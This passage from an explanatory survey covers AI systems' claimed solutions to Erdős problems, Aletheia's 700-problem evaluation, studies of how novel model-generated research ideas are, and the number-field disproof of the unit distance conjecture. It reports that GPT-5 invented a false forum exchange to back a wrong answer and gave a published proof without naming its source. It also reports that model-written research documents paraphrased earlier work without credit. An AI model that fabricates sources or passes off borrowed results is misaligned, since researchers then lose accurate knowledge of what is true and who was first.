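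GPT-5 did contribute a new idea to one problem on the list, problem 848. Sawhney and Sellke solved the problem using that idea and earlier suggestions by three commenters on the website.

### A proof without its source

In the October episode, the model named the papers it had found, and people misdescribed them. The opposite can also happen, as the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe in the collection by Bubeck and colleagues. They asked GPT-5 about binary codes in which each string marks some of the pairs among $n$ points. They wanted to know how many parity checks (rules that the number of marks among certain pairs must be even) are needed to guarantee that no string in the code marks exactly the pairs within a group of two or more points.

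GPT-5 at first repeatedly gave an answer of about $n$, supported by several faulty arguments. One response falsely stated that one of the two researchers had asked the question on an internet forum and received that answer. When they objected, GPT-5 produced an elegant and correct proof that at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ checks are necessary. Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction showing that this number is also enough. They were excited to have settled a question they had wondered about for years, until they learned that Noga Alon had published the same result nearly three years earlier, with exactly the proof that GPT-5 gave.

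In a new session, the researchers asked GPT-5 Pro whether it knew anything about the question, and it named Alon's paper. It had not given this source when asked for a proof, and a person who only wants a proof may never ask for background.

### Erdős problem 333

In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price, who had left college without a degree, started giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier than they were. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333. He believed it was the first time a model had, by itself, solved an Erdős problem that no person had solved.

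A set of whole numbers has density zero if its share of the numbers up to $N$ shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. The problem is whether, for every such set $A$, there is a set $B$ with far fewer than $\sqrt{N}$ members up to $N$ such that every member of $A$ is the sum of two members of $B$. The answer is no, which follows almost immediately from a theorem that Erdős and D. J. Newman published in 1977. Erdős published the question in 1980, so he seems to have overlooked his own result.

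Another user pointed this out within hours. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time he had "fallen for this", and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. A team led by Google DeepMind already knew about the 1977 paper because its system had found it during a much larger search.

### Seven hundred problems

That search is the best early evidence of how often such claims hold up when checked. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom's website marked as open. Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini model, writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Automatic checking, also in prose, reduced the output to 212 candidate solutions, and mathematicians graded 200 of these.

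They found that 137 (68.5%) of the 200 proofs that passed the automatic filter were fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 (6.5% of the 200) answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. It can be hard to tell what that question is. For Problem 75, Aletheia correctly answered the version on the website, which accurately copied a 1995 paper by Erdős. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated his own problem in that paper.

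Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 meaningful answers into four categories:

| Category | What happened | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Aletheia found the first known solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial solution | Aletheia was first to answer one part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Aletheia worked out a solution, and people later found it in earlier work | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
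| Literature identification | Aletheia found a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

Four answers were therefore new and nine were old, though the paper originally counted more as new. In February 2026 Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's website, noticed that the solution to problem 935 used the same construction as a comment he had posted in November on another problem's page. The researchers moved problem 935 to the third category, which left five new answers, and the count has since fallen to four.

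The term *autonomous resolution* makes Aletheia's solution to Problem 652 sound more impressive than it was. The problem concerns $n$ points in the plane and how few different distances there can be from one of them to the rest. Take the $k$ points with the fewest distances, and around each draw a circle for every distance that occurs. Each of the other $n-k$ points then lies on $k$ of these circles, which gives at least $k(n-k)$ cases of a point lying on a circle. A 1998 theorem of János Pach and Micha Sharir limits how many such cases there can be for a given number of points and circles, so there must be a fair number of circles, and hence of distances. This is recombination within a field, because geometers already used such theorems to study distances. Aletheia also misstated the exponents of a theorem, which it cited from a 1992 paper that the researchers couldn't find, so they had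 to substitute the correct version.

Problem 654 needed even less. It asks whether $n$ points, no four of them on a circle, must include one with nearly $n$ different distances to the others. Erdős guessed that they must, but called this "perhaps too optimistic". Aletheia found a counterexample by placing half the points on one axis, at powers of 2 and their negatives, and half on the other, at powers of 3 and their negatives. By symmetry, each point is at the same distance from both members of every pair on the other axis, so no point has more than about $\tfrac34 n$ different distances. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

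The rediscoveries raise the same worry as the case of Alon's proof. Problem 397 was essentially a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's olympiad team. The answer to problem 1089 was in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently written without knowledge that Erdős had posed the problem. Aletheia's reasoning trace shows that it never opened that paper but mentioned the 1983 sequel many times. Feng and colleagues call this a very likely case of "subconscious" plagiarism. They could check whether the agent had looked up a solution while working, but not whether the model had learned it in training.

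*From Solvers to Research* (2026) argues that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate, because the 13 include both new proofs and results found in old papers, and the 700 problems were only labeled open, not confirmed to be. Later collections have also labeled solved problems as open. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a set of open research problems for testing models, had to drop a question about groups because its answer was already in the literature.

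### Do experts recognise a new idea?

In mathematics, an earlier proof usually settles who was first. Most sciences have no such clear test, so researchers have asked experts to judge models' ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 specialists in natural language processing. Forty-nine of them each wrote a research proposal on one of seven topics, and a system based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 reviewers scored them without knowing which came from people.

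On a ten-point scale, reviewers gave the model's proposals an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human proposals 4.84, a statistically significant difference. They rated the model's ideas as slightly less feasible, but that gap could have been chance. The comparison was a little unfair to the people, most of whom had thought of their idea just for the study. The model also repeated itself, a weakness that individual scores don't show. Of the 4,000 rough ideas it produced on each topic, only about 200 were distinct.

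The model's advantage disappeared once people tried the ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned the proposals to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. A proposal can impress readers even if it has flaws that only show up when somebody runs the experiment.

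Some of the apparent novelty may also have been borrowed. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by models. The experts judged that 24% either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed these cases with the researchers who wrote the original papers. These documents did not credit the originals, and automatic plagiarism detectors did not reliably catch the copying.

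These results don't contradict the high novelty scores, because Si's reviewers rated how new ideas seemed to them, whereas Gupta and Pruthi's experts tried to find where ideas came from. Like the word "open" on Bloom's website, a high novelty score may only mean that the person judging hasn't seen the earlier paper.

### Erdős problem 728

Ten days after the mistake over problem 333, Barreto posted another proof, this time for problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) gives the mathematics and a day-by-day account. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, had turned it into a Lean proof. But the problem's wording on the website was vague, and other users decided that Barreto had answered only part of what Erdős meant. On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the intended version.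 The reply was that it could, and the next day Aristotle produced a formal proof.

The problem asks how much larger than $n$ the sum $a+b$ can be if $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$. Without further conditions there are trivial examples, so $a$ and $b$ must both stay below a fixed fraction of $n$. The proof shows that the excess $k=a+b-n$ can be about any constant times $\log n$. It sets $n=2m$, $b=m$ and $a=m+k$, after which the condition becomes

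$$\binom{m+k}{k}\ \text{divides}\ \binom{2m}{m}.$$

This holds if every prime $p$ divides the right-hand side at least as many times as the left. By a classical theorem of Ernst Kummer, the count on the right is the number of carries when adding $m$ to itself in base $p$. For example, $\binom{6}{3}=20$ is divisible by 2 exactly twice, and adding 3 to itself in binary ($11+11=110$) takes two carries.

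So $m$ must produce many carries in every prime base $p$ up to $2k$, and none of the numbers $m+1,\dots,m+k$ may be divisible by an unusually high power of $p$. Larger primes cause no trouble. The digits of a randomly chosen $m$ behave much like random digits, and on average at least a third are big enough to force a carry. Numbers that fail either requirement are therefore rare. Even when the failures for all primes up to $2k$ are added up, some $m$ still meets both requirements for every one of these primes.

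A user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature for one to Problem 728 and found none. Tao also vouched that the AI systems had worked without a mathematical hint from a person, which some users had doubted. Problem 728 thus passed the tests that the earlier claims had failed, since people had agreed on what the question was, Lean had checked the proof, and the search had found no earlier solution. Sothanaphan concedes that no search can prove that an earlier solution doesn't exist.

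But the method was familiar. Erdős had worked on a closely related divisibility question in 1968, and in 2015 Carl Pomerance had used Kummer's theorem and the near-randomness of digits to study the divisors of the same number, $\binom{2m}{m}$. When users of the website asked Pomerance about the new proof, he replied that he should be able to modify his own argument to get a similar result. He soon did, and his bound was slightly stronger than the one Sothanaphan had first drawn from the AI's proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) accordingly describes the problem as open but minor. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle had solved it by recombining ideas within number theory.

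## How did a model use number theory to refute a geometry conjecture?

Unlike Problem 728, which was minor, the unit distance problem is one of the best-known questions in geometry. Erdős posed it in 1946, and on 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had refuted his conjecture about it. The company describes the model as general-purpose, not built for mathematics, and says it was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. Sawin (2026) reports in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that Lijie Chen ran the model, and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked its proof. Nine outside mathematicians then wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which contains a shorter proof and a comment from each of them.

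### The problem

Given $n$ points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* uses nine dots as an example. A line gives 8 pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. A better arrangement gives 18. It consists of three copies of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, shifted to the corners of another such triangle that points in a different direction. Each of the nine points is then one unit from two points in its own copy and two in the other copies.

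One can continue in this way, starting from a single point and copying the whole arrangement one unit away in a new direction at each step. After $d$ steps there are $2^d$ points, each with $d$ partners. They form the flat shadow of a $d$-dimensional cube, tilted so that every edge has a shadow of length 1. Each of the $n$ points has only $\log_2 n$ partners, but the idea of projecting a high-dimensional object onto the plane turns out to matter.

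Erdős found a better arrangement, described below, and conjectured that nobody could do much better. Under his conjecture, the number of pairs is at most $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The average number of partners per point would then grow more slowly than any fixed positive power of $n$, such as $n^{0.01}$. A refutation requires arbitrarily large arrangements in which points have at least $n^{\delta}$ partners on average, for some fixed $\delta$ above zero.

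The best proven upper bound was well above the conjectured one. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains that Erdős got an upper bound from graph theory. Two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points, so for any two points, at most two others are at distance 1 from both. This limits the number of pairs at distance 1 to about $n^{3/2}$. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered this to about $n^{4/3}$, and nobody has improved the exponent since. Terence Tao gives one reason in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on his blog What's new. If a parabola replaces the unit circle in the definition of distance, some arrangements reach $n^{4/3}$, so a better bound would have to use a property of circles that parabolas lack.

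### Erdős's grid

Erdős used a grid of points with whole-number coordinates. If two points differ by $a$ in one direction and $b$ in the other, the distance between them is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. A distance therefore occurs often if its square can be written as a sum of two squares in many ways.

| Number | Prime factors | As a sum of two squares | Ways, counting signs and order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $1^2+2^2$ | 8 |
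| 65 | 5, 13 | $1^2+8^2$, $4^2+7^2$ | 16 |
| 1105 | 5, 13, 17 | $4^2+33^2$, $9^2+32^2$, $12^2+31^2$, $23^2+24^2$ | 32 |

In a large grid, every point that isn't near the edge has 32 others at distance $\sqrt{1105}$. Shrinking the grid by that factor puts those 32 points at unit distance.

The doubling in the last column is easiest to explain with Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i^2=-1$. Multiplying $a+bi$ by its conjugate $a-bi$ gives $a^2+b^2$. Some ordinary primes are no longer prime among the Gaussian integers:

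$$5=(2+i)(2-i),\qquad 13=(3+2i)(3-2i),\qquad 17=(4+i)(4-i).$$

Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a number whose product with its conjugate contains all six factors, and so equals 1105. For instance, $(2+i)(3+2i)(4+i)=9+32i$, and changing the last factor to $4-i$ gives $23+24i$. There are eight ways to choose the factors, and each result can be multiplied by $1$, $i$, $-1$ or $-i$, which makes 32 numbers. Every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 splits like this, so including another such prime doubles the count.

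Suppose we use $t$ such primes, all of size about $T$. Their product is about $T^t$, and the grid needs about that many points to contain the distance we want. So $n$ is about $T^t$, and each point has about

$$2^t = n^{\log 2/\log T}$$

partners. This looks like a fixed power of $n$, but it isn't. To make $n$ larger, Erdős had to use more primes, and since there are only so many small ones, $T$ had to grow too. The exponent $\log 2/\log T$ then creeps towards zero.

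### More factors from the same primes

The model's proof avoids this by replacing the Gaussian integers with larger number systems. A number field consists of all the numbers that arithmetic can produce from the fractions and one or more roots of a polynomial. Its degree is the number of coordinates needed to describe an element. Adding $i$ to the fractions gives a field of degree 2, with elements $a+bi$. Adding $i$ and $\sqrt5$ gives one of degree 4, with elements $a+bi+c\sqrt5+di\sqrt5$. Each field has its own integers, which can have their own prime factors.

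In larger fields, a prime can split further. For example, 101 equals $(10+i)(10-i)$ and also $(11+2\sqrt5)(11-2\sqrt5)$. In the field that contains both $i$ and $\sqrt5$, it has four prime factors. In a suitable field of degree $D$, it has $D$ prime factors, in $D/2$ conjugate pairs.

Tao's rough calculation shows what this gains. With $t$ primes of size about $T$ in a field of degree $D$, there are $Dt/2$ pairs to choose from, and so $2^{Dt/2}$ choices. The number of points grows as well, because each point now has $D$ coordinates, and $n$ is about $T^{Dt/2}$. Each point therefore has about

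$$2^{Dt/2} = n^{\log 2/\log T}$$

partners. The exponent is the same as before, but now there are two ways to make $n$ large. Erdős kept $D$ at 2 and increased the number of primes. The model's construction keeps the primes the same and increases the degree, so $T$ never grows and the exponent stays put.

This calculation assumes that the integers of these fields don't get much sparser as the degree rises, and that they factor into primes as neatly as ordinary integers do. Neither assumption is quite true, and most of the proof is about limiting the resulting losses.

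### From a lattice to the plane

An element of a number field can be represented by several different complex numbers, because replacing $\sqrt5$ by $-\sqrt5$ throughout, for example, preserves the rules of arithmetic. The fields in the proof have degree $2f$, and each element has $f$ such representations, counting each conjugate pair once. Using all $f$ as coordinates turns the field's integers into a lattice, a regular grid of points in $f$ complex dimensions. Keeping only one coordinate projects the lattice onto the plane. The projection of the whole lattice would be dense in the plane, so the construction uses only the points whose $f$ coordinates all have magnitude at most some fixed $R$.

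The proof uses CM fields, in which an element that has magnitude 1 in one coordinate has magnitude 1 in all of them. Adding such an element to a lattice point whose coordinates all have magnitude at most $R-1$ gives a point whose coordinates all have magnitude at most $R$. The new point is therefore still in the collection, and in the plane it is one unit from the original. The more elements of magnitude 1 the lattice has, the more partners each point has at distance 1.

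A lemma in the companion paper works out how many such elements are enough. Alon and colleagues suppose that there are at least $u^f$ of them. They let $\delta$ be a distance such that every nonzero lattice point has some coordinate of magnitude at least $\delta$, and let $v$ measure how thinly the lattice fills space, relative to that distance. The construction then has at most $(9R^2/\delta^2)^f$ points. The number of unit distances, counting each pair in both orders, is at least

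$$\left(\frac{\pi u R^2}{4v\delta^2}\right)^f.$$

Dividing this by the bound on the number of points gives $(\pi u/36v)^f$. If $u>36v/\pi$, the quantity in brackets is greater than 1, so the number of distances per point grows exponentially with $f$. With $R$ and $\delta$ fixed, the number of points $n$ grows at most exponentially with $f$. One exponential function of $f$ is a fixed power of another, so the number of distances per point grows at least as fast as some fixed positive power of $n$, as the refutation requires.

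### Finding enough numbers of magnitude 1

Dividing the Gaussian integer $4+i$ by its conjugate gives $(15+8i)/17$, which has magnitude 1 because the two numbers have the same magnitude. A second lemma gives many such fractions in larger fields. If 101 splits into $f$ conjugate pairs of factors, each product uses $k$ factors from every pair, with repeats allowed. One member of a pair can appear anywhere from 0 to $k$ times, and the other makes up the rest, so there are $k+1$ options per pair and $(k+1)^f$ products in total.

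The difficulty here is that unique factorisation can fail. If one adds $\sqrt{-5}$ to the integers, then 6 is both $2\times3$ and $(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$, and none of these four factors can be broken down further. Number theorists recover unique factorisation by using prime ideals, which behave like primes but needn't correspond to actual numbers. The ideals of a field fall into a finite number of classes, called the class number, $h$. The ratio of two ideals in the same class does come from an actual number.

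By the pigeonhole principle, at least $(k+1)^f/h$ of the products are in the same class, where $h$ is the class number. Dividing each of them by one fixed member of that class gives actual numbers $\alpha$, and dividing each $\alpha$ by its conjugate gives a number of magnitude 1. Losing the factor of $h$ is harmless as long as $h$ grows only exponentially with $f$.

Both losses depend on the discriminant, a number that measures how thinly a field's integers are spread. Its $D$th root, for a field of degree $D$, is the root discriminant. If that stays below some $r$ as the degree grows, Alon and colleagues can take $u=(k+1)/r^2$ and $v=r/2$, and the condition $u>36v/\pi$ becomes

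$$k+1>\frac{18r^3}{\pi}.$$

Since $r$ is fixed, one can choose a large enough $k$. The fractions then have denominators of up to $101^{2k}$, which makes $\delta$ extremely small and the final exponent very close to 1, but still above it.

### Why such fields exist

The proof needs infinitely many fields, of ever higher degree, such that 101 splits completely in each and their root discriminants all stay below a fixed number. Obvious families of fields don't work. For example, adding the square roots of more and more primes makes the root discriminant grow without limit.

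The discriminant is built from the primes that ramify, meaning that they have a repeated factor in the larger field, as 5 does in $5=(\sqrt5)^2$. If only a few fixed primes may ramify, and none ramifies too badly, the root discriminant stays bounded. The companion paper lets the primes in $T=\{3,5,7,11,13,17\}$ ramify, and adding $i$ brings in 2, so $r$ can be the product of all seven primes, 510,510. The construction starts by adding $\sqrt5$, $\sqrt{13}$, $\sqrt{17}$, $\sqrt{21}$ and $\sqrt{33}$ to the fractions, which gives a field of degree 32. Further fields are then built on top of it, though it isn't obvious that this tower goes on forever.

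Golod and Shafarevich found a test for this in 1964. The symmetries of all the allowed fields together form a group, which can be described by generators (symmetries that combine to produce all the others) and relations (equations that the generators satisfy). More relations make a group smaller. A group of this type with $d$ generators and at most $d^2/4$ relations must be infinite. This group has 5 generators, so the limit is $25/4 = 6.25$. The tower needs at most 5 relations, and forcing 101 to split completely adds one more, for a total of at most 6. The group is therefore infinite, and the tower contains fields of arbitrarily high degree. Forcing a second prime to split would have brought the count to 7, which is too many for the test to work with this choice of $T$.

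Alon and colleagues get an exponent of about $1+6.24\times10^{-38}$ from these numbers. The excess over 1 is so small partly because they chose the smallest $k$ that works, about $7.6\times10^{17}$. Doubling $k$ in their formula would raise the excess to roughly $2.5\times10^{-20}$, but they didn't need a larger value because any fixed excess refutes the conjecture.

The model's own proof was somewhat more complicated. It used $k=1$ and several split primes instead of one prime with a large $k$, so it had to keep a tower infinite while imposing many more relations. It also built the tower from steps of degree 3 rather than 2. Will Sawin of Princeton thought of using a single prime and Victor Wang suggested steps of degree 2, which made the proof simpler.

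Sawin then raised the exponent to 1.014 by tightening every step. He allowed 14 primes to ramify (2 and the 13 smallest odd primes), drew factors from 22 primes that didn't have to split completely, and replaced the class number with a smaller quantity. With this exponent, each doubling of the number of points adds about 1% to the number of partners per point. By July, according to What's new, the record was about 1.0358. Sawin also proved that arguments of this form can't raise the exponent above about 1.243, so even the best version would fall short of $4/3$.

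### Which parts were new?

Specialists had already published nearly all the parts of the proof. Erdős's grid is the same construction over the Gaussian integers. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar pigeonhole argument to study class groups, following a suggestion by Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan. They needed only one number from the argument, whereas the proof requires exponentially many. In 2021, Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna showed how to add relations to an infinite tower so that chosen primes split, even infinitely many at once.

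Mathematicians had also used towers to get good lattices before. Hendrik Lenstra built error-correcting codes from towers in 1986, and Litsyn and Tsfasman used them a year later to pack spheres. A high-dimensional lattice is a natural thing to try on those problems because they are high-dimensional themselves, but the unit distance problem is about the plane.

Alon and colleagues say the new ingredient is letting the field's degree go to infinity. Other researchers had already counted numbers of magnitude 1 in a fixed CM field, but nobody had held the primes fixed, let the field grow, and projected the result onto the plane to get repeated distances. The two lemmas that make this work are short, and the authors present them as the main novelty. The proof is a clear example of using number theory to solve a geometry problem, and it is a closer parallel to Dvir's use of polynomials than anything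 models had done before. It doesn't introduce a new concept, because every object in it already had a name.

### What the reasoning trace shows

The companion paper quotes a passage from the trace in which the model seems to arrive at the idea. According to the passage, algebraic numbers can in principle describe the best arrangements, but their degree might be enormous. The passage then suggests that this is "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples" and that "Number fields deserve a closer look."

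Arul Shankar, a number theorist who contributed to the paper, reports that most of the trace consists of attempts to build a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then slowed down at a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that" and worked that idea out methodically. Based on the trace, Wang thinks the model probably used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, though the write-up doesn't cite it.

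These observations are limited because outside experts saw only an edited version of the trace, as Scientific American reports. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* describes what OpenAI published as a "rewritten summary". A summary can preserve the order in which ideas came up, but it doesn't reliably show how much effort went into each. Whoever shortened the trace may also have cut mostly failed attempts to prove the conjecture. The model wrote the proof itself in one attempt, but people then improved its presentation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

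### Why did people miss it?

In his comment, Thomas Bloom lists four conditions that a mathematician would have had to meet to find the disproof. They would have had to spend serious time on the problem, spend that time trying to disprove what Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to extend his grid to other number fields, and know enough class field theory (the theory behind these towers) to see that existing theorems could complete the proof. Each condition is plausible alone, but few people met all four.

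The second condition probably excluded the most people. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who had thought about the problem a little, says it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. One reason to believe the conjecture was that it would have implied another of Erdős's conjectures, about how few different distances $n$ points can have, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had essentially proved. Mathematicians had also shown that the conjecture holds for "most" ways of measuring distance in the plane, though ordinary distance turned out to be an exception. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's researchers asked the model whether Erdős was right, which left both answers open.

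Bloom's third condition was harder to meet than it sounds. Sawin points out that the natural way to extend Erdős's construction is to choose another field, keep it fixed, and take larger and larger pieces of it. This gives essentially Erdős's bound again, whichever field one picks, because the exponent $\log 2/\log T$ in Tao's formula doesn't contain the degree. Someone who tried fields of degree 4, 8 and 16 this way would see no improvement and would reasonably conclude that the field didn't matter. The bound improves only if the primes stop growing while the degree increases, and the failed attempts would give no hint of this.

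Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who won a Fields Medal two months after the announcement and left for OpenAI, came close to finding a counterexample. He had briefly looked for one at the suggestion of Boris Alexeev, using families of fields whose degree stayed bounded. He thought of letting the degree increase, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. It involves many choices, such as the size of the primes, the size of the region and how much splitting to demand, and it is hard to keep one's intuition while handling them all at once. Tsimerman suspects that models have an advantage here because they can work on such problems for longer without being overwhelmed.

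His attempt is the best evidence that the step was not obvious. He had the right background, was looking for a counterexample, and considered the right idea, but dropped it. His attempt also shows that someone with his background could think of the idea.

Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard believes that if someone had assembled the same nine people a month earlier to find a counterexample, and they had spent as much time on it as they later spent on the model's proof, they would have found one. She may well be right, but her hypothetical team would already know to look for a counterexample, which Gowers counts as one of the most valuable hints an expert could receive. Wood herself says that without the model's proof, nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group.

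### How original was the model?

Shankar calls the argument a very "human" but extremely ingenious proof, and concludes that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Others who know the proof well are more reserved. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" and that it executed "like an amazing mathematician". Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, said the model "got lucky" in finding a case where experts had tried and missed something, but added that such cases may not be rare.

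Bubeck's remark carries some weight because his employer had every reason to claim more. But he and Shankar mostly disagree about what counts as original. The proof used old tools, but the decision to fix the primes and increase the degree in a problem about the plane was new. The proof has very little originality if that means inventing tools, but a great deal if it includes seeing what an existing tool is good for, which is the kind Patel asked about in 2023.

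Litt's word "lucky" is harder to assess. OpenAI ran the model on many problems, and success on one is weak evidence of how it would do on another. But luck can't explain how the model worked the idea out. A random search might have turned up the idea of using number fields of high degree, but the proof still required choosing the right fields and controlling the class number.

The result is a counterexample, but Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians might soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn the truth, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things, whereas he expected a proof to need a major new idea. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's leading journal, without hesitation. Bloom asks whether the proof taught mathematicians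 anything about geometry, and answers with "a moderated yes". The proof introduced no new geometric tools, but it showed that number theory bears on such questions far more than geometers had suspected.

### What followed

Within days, people had used the idea to disprove another famous conjecture. For a set $A$ of numbers, let $A+A$ be the set of all sums of two members and $AA$ the set of all products. The numbers from 1 to $n$ have few different sums but many products, while the powers of 2 have few products but many sums. Erdős conjectured in the 1970s that no set can have few of both, and specifically that the larger of $|A+A|$ and $|AA|$ is always at least $|A|^{2-o(1)}$. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed arbitrarily large sets of real numbers for which both sizes are at most $|A|^{2-c}$, for some fixed $c > 0$.

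They started from an example by Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley, in which one multiplies every member of an interval by every member of a short geometric progression, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. This reduces both counts, but only slightly, because the powers of 2 are so thinly spread. Bloom and colleagues moved it to number fields of high degree and replaced the powers with units, which are integers whose reciprocals are also integers. For instance, $2+\sqrt3$ is a unit because $(2+\sqrt3)(2-\sqrt3)=1$. In a field of high degree, units are far more plentiful than powers of 2, and multiplying by a moderately sized unit doesn't move a number very far. In degree $d$, their sets satisfy

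$$|A+A|\le C^d|A| \quad\text{and}\quad |AA|\le 2^{-d}|A|^2$$

for a constant $C$. Because $|A|$ can itself be exponential in $d$, the factor $2^{-d}$ is worth a fixed power of $|A|$. They estimate that $c$ can be at least 0.00000087. The conjecture remains open for whole numbers, the case Erdős cared about most.

This proof was almost entirely human work. The four mathematicians say that OpenAI's result inspired them to try fields of large degree again. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, and it contributed a short argument that replaced a harder theorem about units. Bloom, who had already thought about the problem quite a bit, was surprised. In a New Scientist remark quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, he said that people are "willing to try a bit harder" when they have reason to think a result is within reach. Once they had the hint that high degree can help, experts needed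 only days to settle a conjecture of similar fame, which supports Wood's view of the unit distance problem.

The blog Computational Complexity (2026) half-jokingly reviewed the sum-product proof by the standards people apply to AI. It noted that the necessary ideas already existed, but that the right combination was hard to find and the techniques weren't standard in the field. The same description fits the model's proof, and few people would criticize Bloom and his colleagues for combining existing ideas.

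Later work confirmed that the growing degree is essential. Lemley and Chew (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, proved that the same kind of construction cannot give a counterexample at any scale if the field stays fixed. This is the sum-product version of the problem Sawin had described, in which someone exploring one field at a time would find nothing.

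Other models and mathematicians found variations on the unit distance proof. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, which Anthropic posted, gets its unit distances from units instead of split primes. As stated, it refutes only a sharper form of the conjecture, because its exponent still tends to 1. Tao describes a more elementary construction from Anthropic's Mythos model. This construction lets the number of primes and the degree grow together, and it needs only fields built from square roots of primes. It gives $n^{1+c/\log\log\log n}$ unit distances, which is between Erdős's bound and OpenAI's. Tao can easily imagine that someone could have found this version first, as a natural change to Erdős's grid, and that someone else could then have added the Golod–Shafarevich towers. Between 1946 and 2026, people may therefore have also missed an easier intermediate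 step.

By the summer the technique was called "vertical amplification". *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) describes the common pattern as a small local gain that the construction repeats across many coordinates, and lists a third success, on the Elekes–Rónyai problem about how few values a polynomial can take on a grid. In November *Power loss for the local Mizohata–Takeuchi estimate on smooth hypersurfaces* (2026) applied ideas from the unit distance and sum-product proofs to harmonic analysis. However, Sawin found serious obstacles to using the method on two of the problems closest to the original, the smallest number of different distances in the plane and unit distances in three dimensions. For different distances, each useful prime contributes a factor only slightly larger than 1, which is too little to make up for the growth of the discriminant.

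## Where did other AI proofs get their ideas?

The unit distance disproof connected two distant subjects, but one such case doesn't show how models usually solve problems. Three other results from 2026 differ from it and from one another. A proof about divisibility used a formula from the study of prime numbers. A proof about graphs extended methods that people had already tried on the same question. A three-line formula, given without explanation, settled a famous conjecture in algebra.

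### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. The primes are one example, and {2, 5, 9, 21} is another. Erdős scored each primitive set by adding up $1/(n\log n)$ for its members $n$. The four numbers above score about 0.91, and the primes score about 1.64. In 1935 Erdős showed that scores can't exceed a fixed limit, and in 2022 Jared Duker Lichtman proved that no primitive set scores higher than the primes.

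In Problem 1196, posed in 1966, Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of a set is at least $x$, the set's score is at most $1+o(1)$, a limit that approaches 1 as $x$ grows. It can't fall below 1, because the numbers with exactly $k$ prime factors have a score close to 1 when $k$ is large. Lichtman had proved a limit of 1.399. In April 2026 Liam Price, who had worked with Kevin Barreto on the earlier Erdős problems, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro without knowing the problem's history. The model found a proof in about 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

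Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, describe the old and new approaches in the same terms, which makes them easy to compare. In a divisibility chain, such as 1, 2, 4, 12, each number divides the next. A primitive set $A$ contains at most one number from any chain. Suppose a random process generates chains, and let $h(n)$ be the probability that the chain passes through $n$. The average number of members of $A$ on the chain is then the sum of their probabilities, so

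$$\sum_{n\in A}h(n)\le 1.$$

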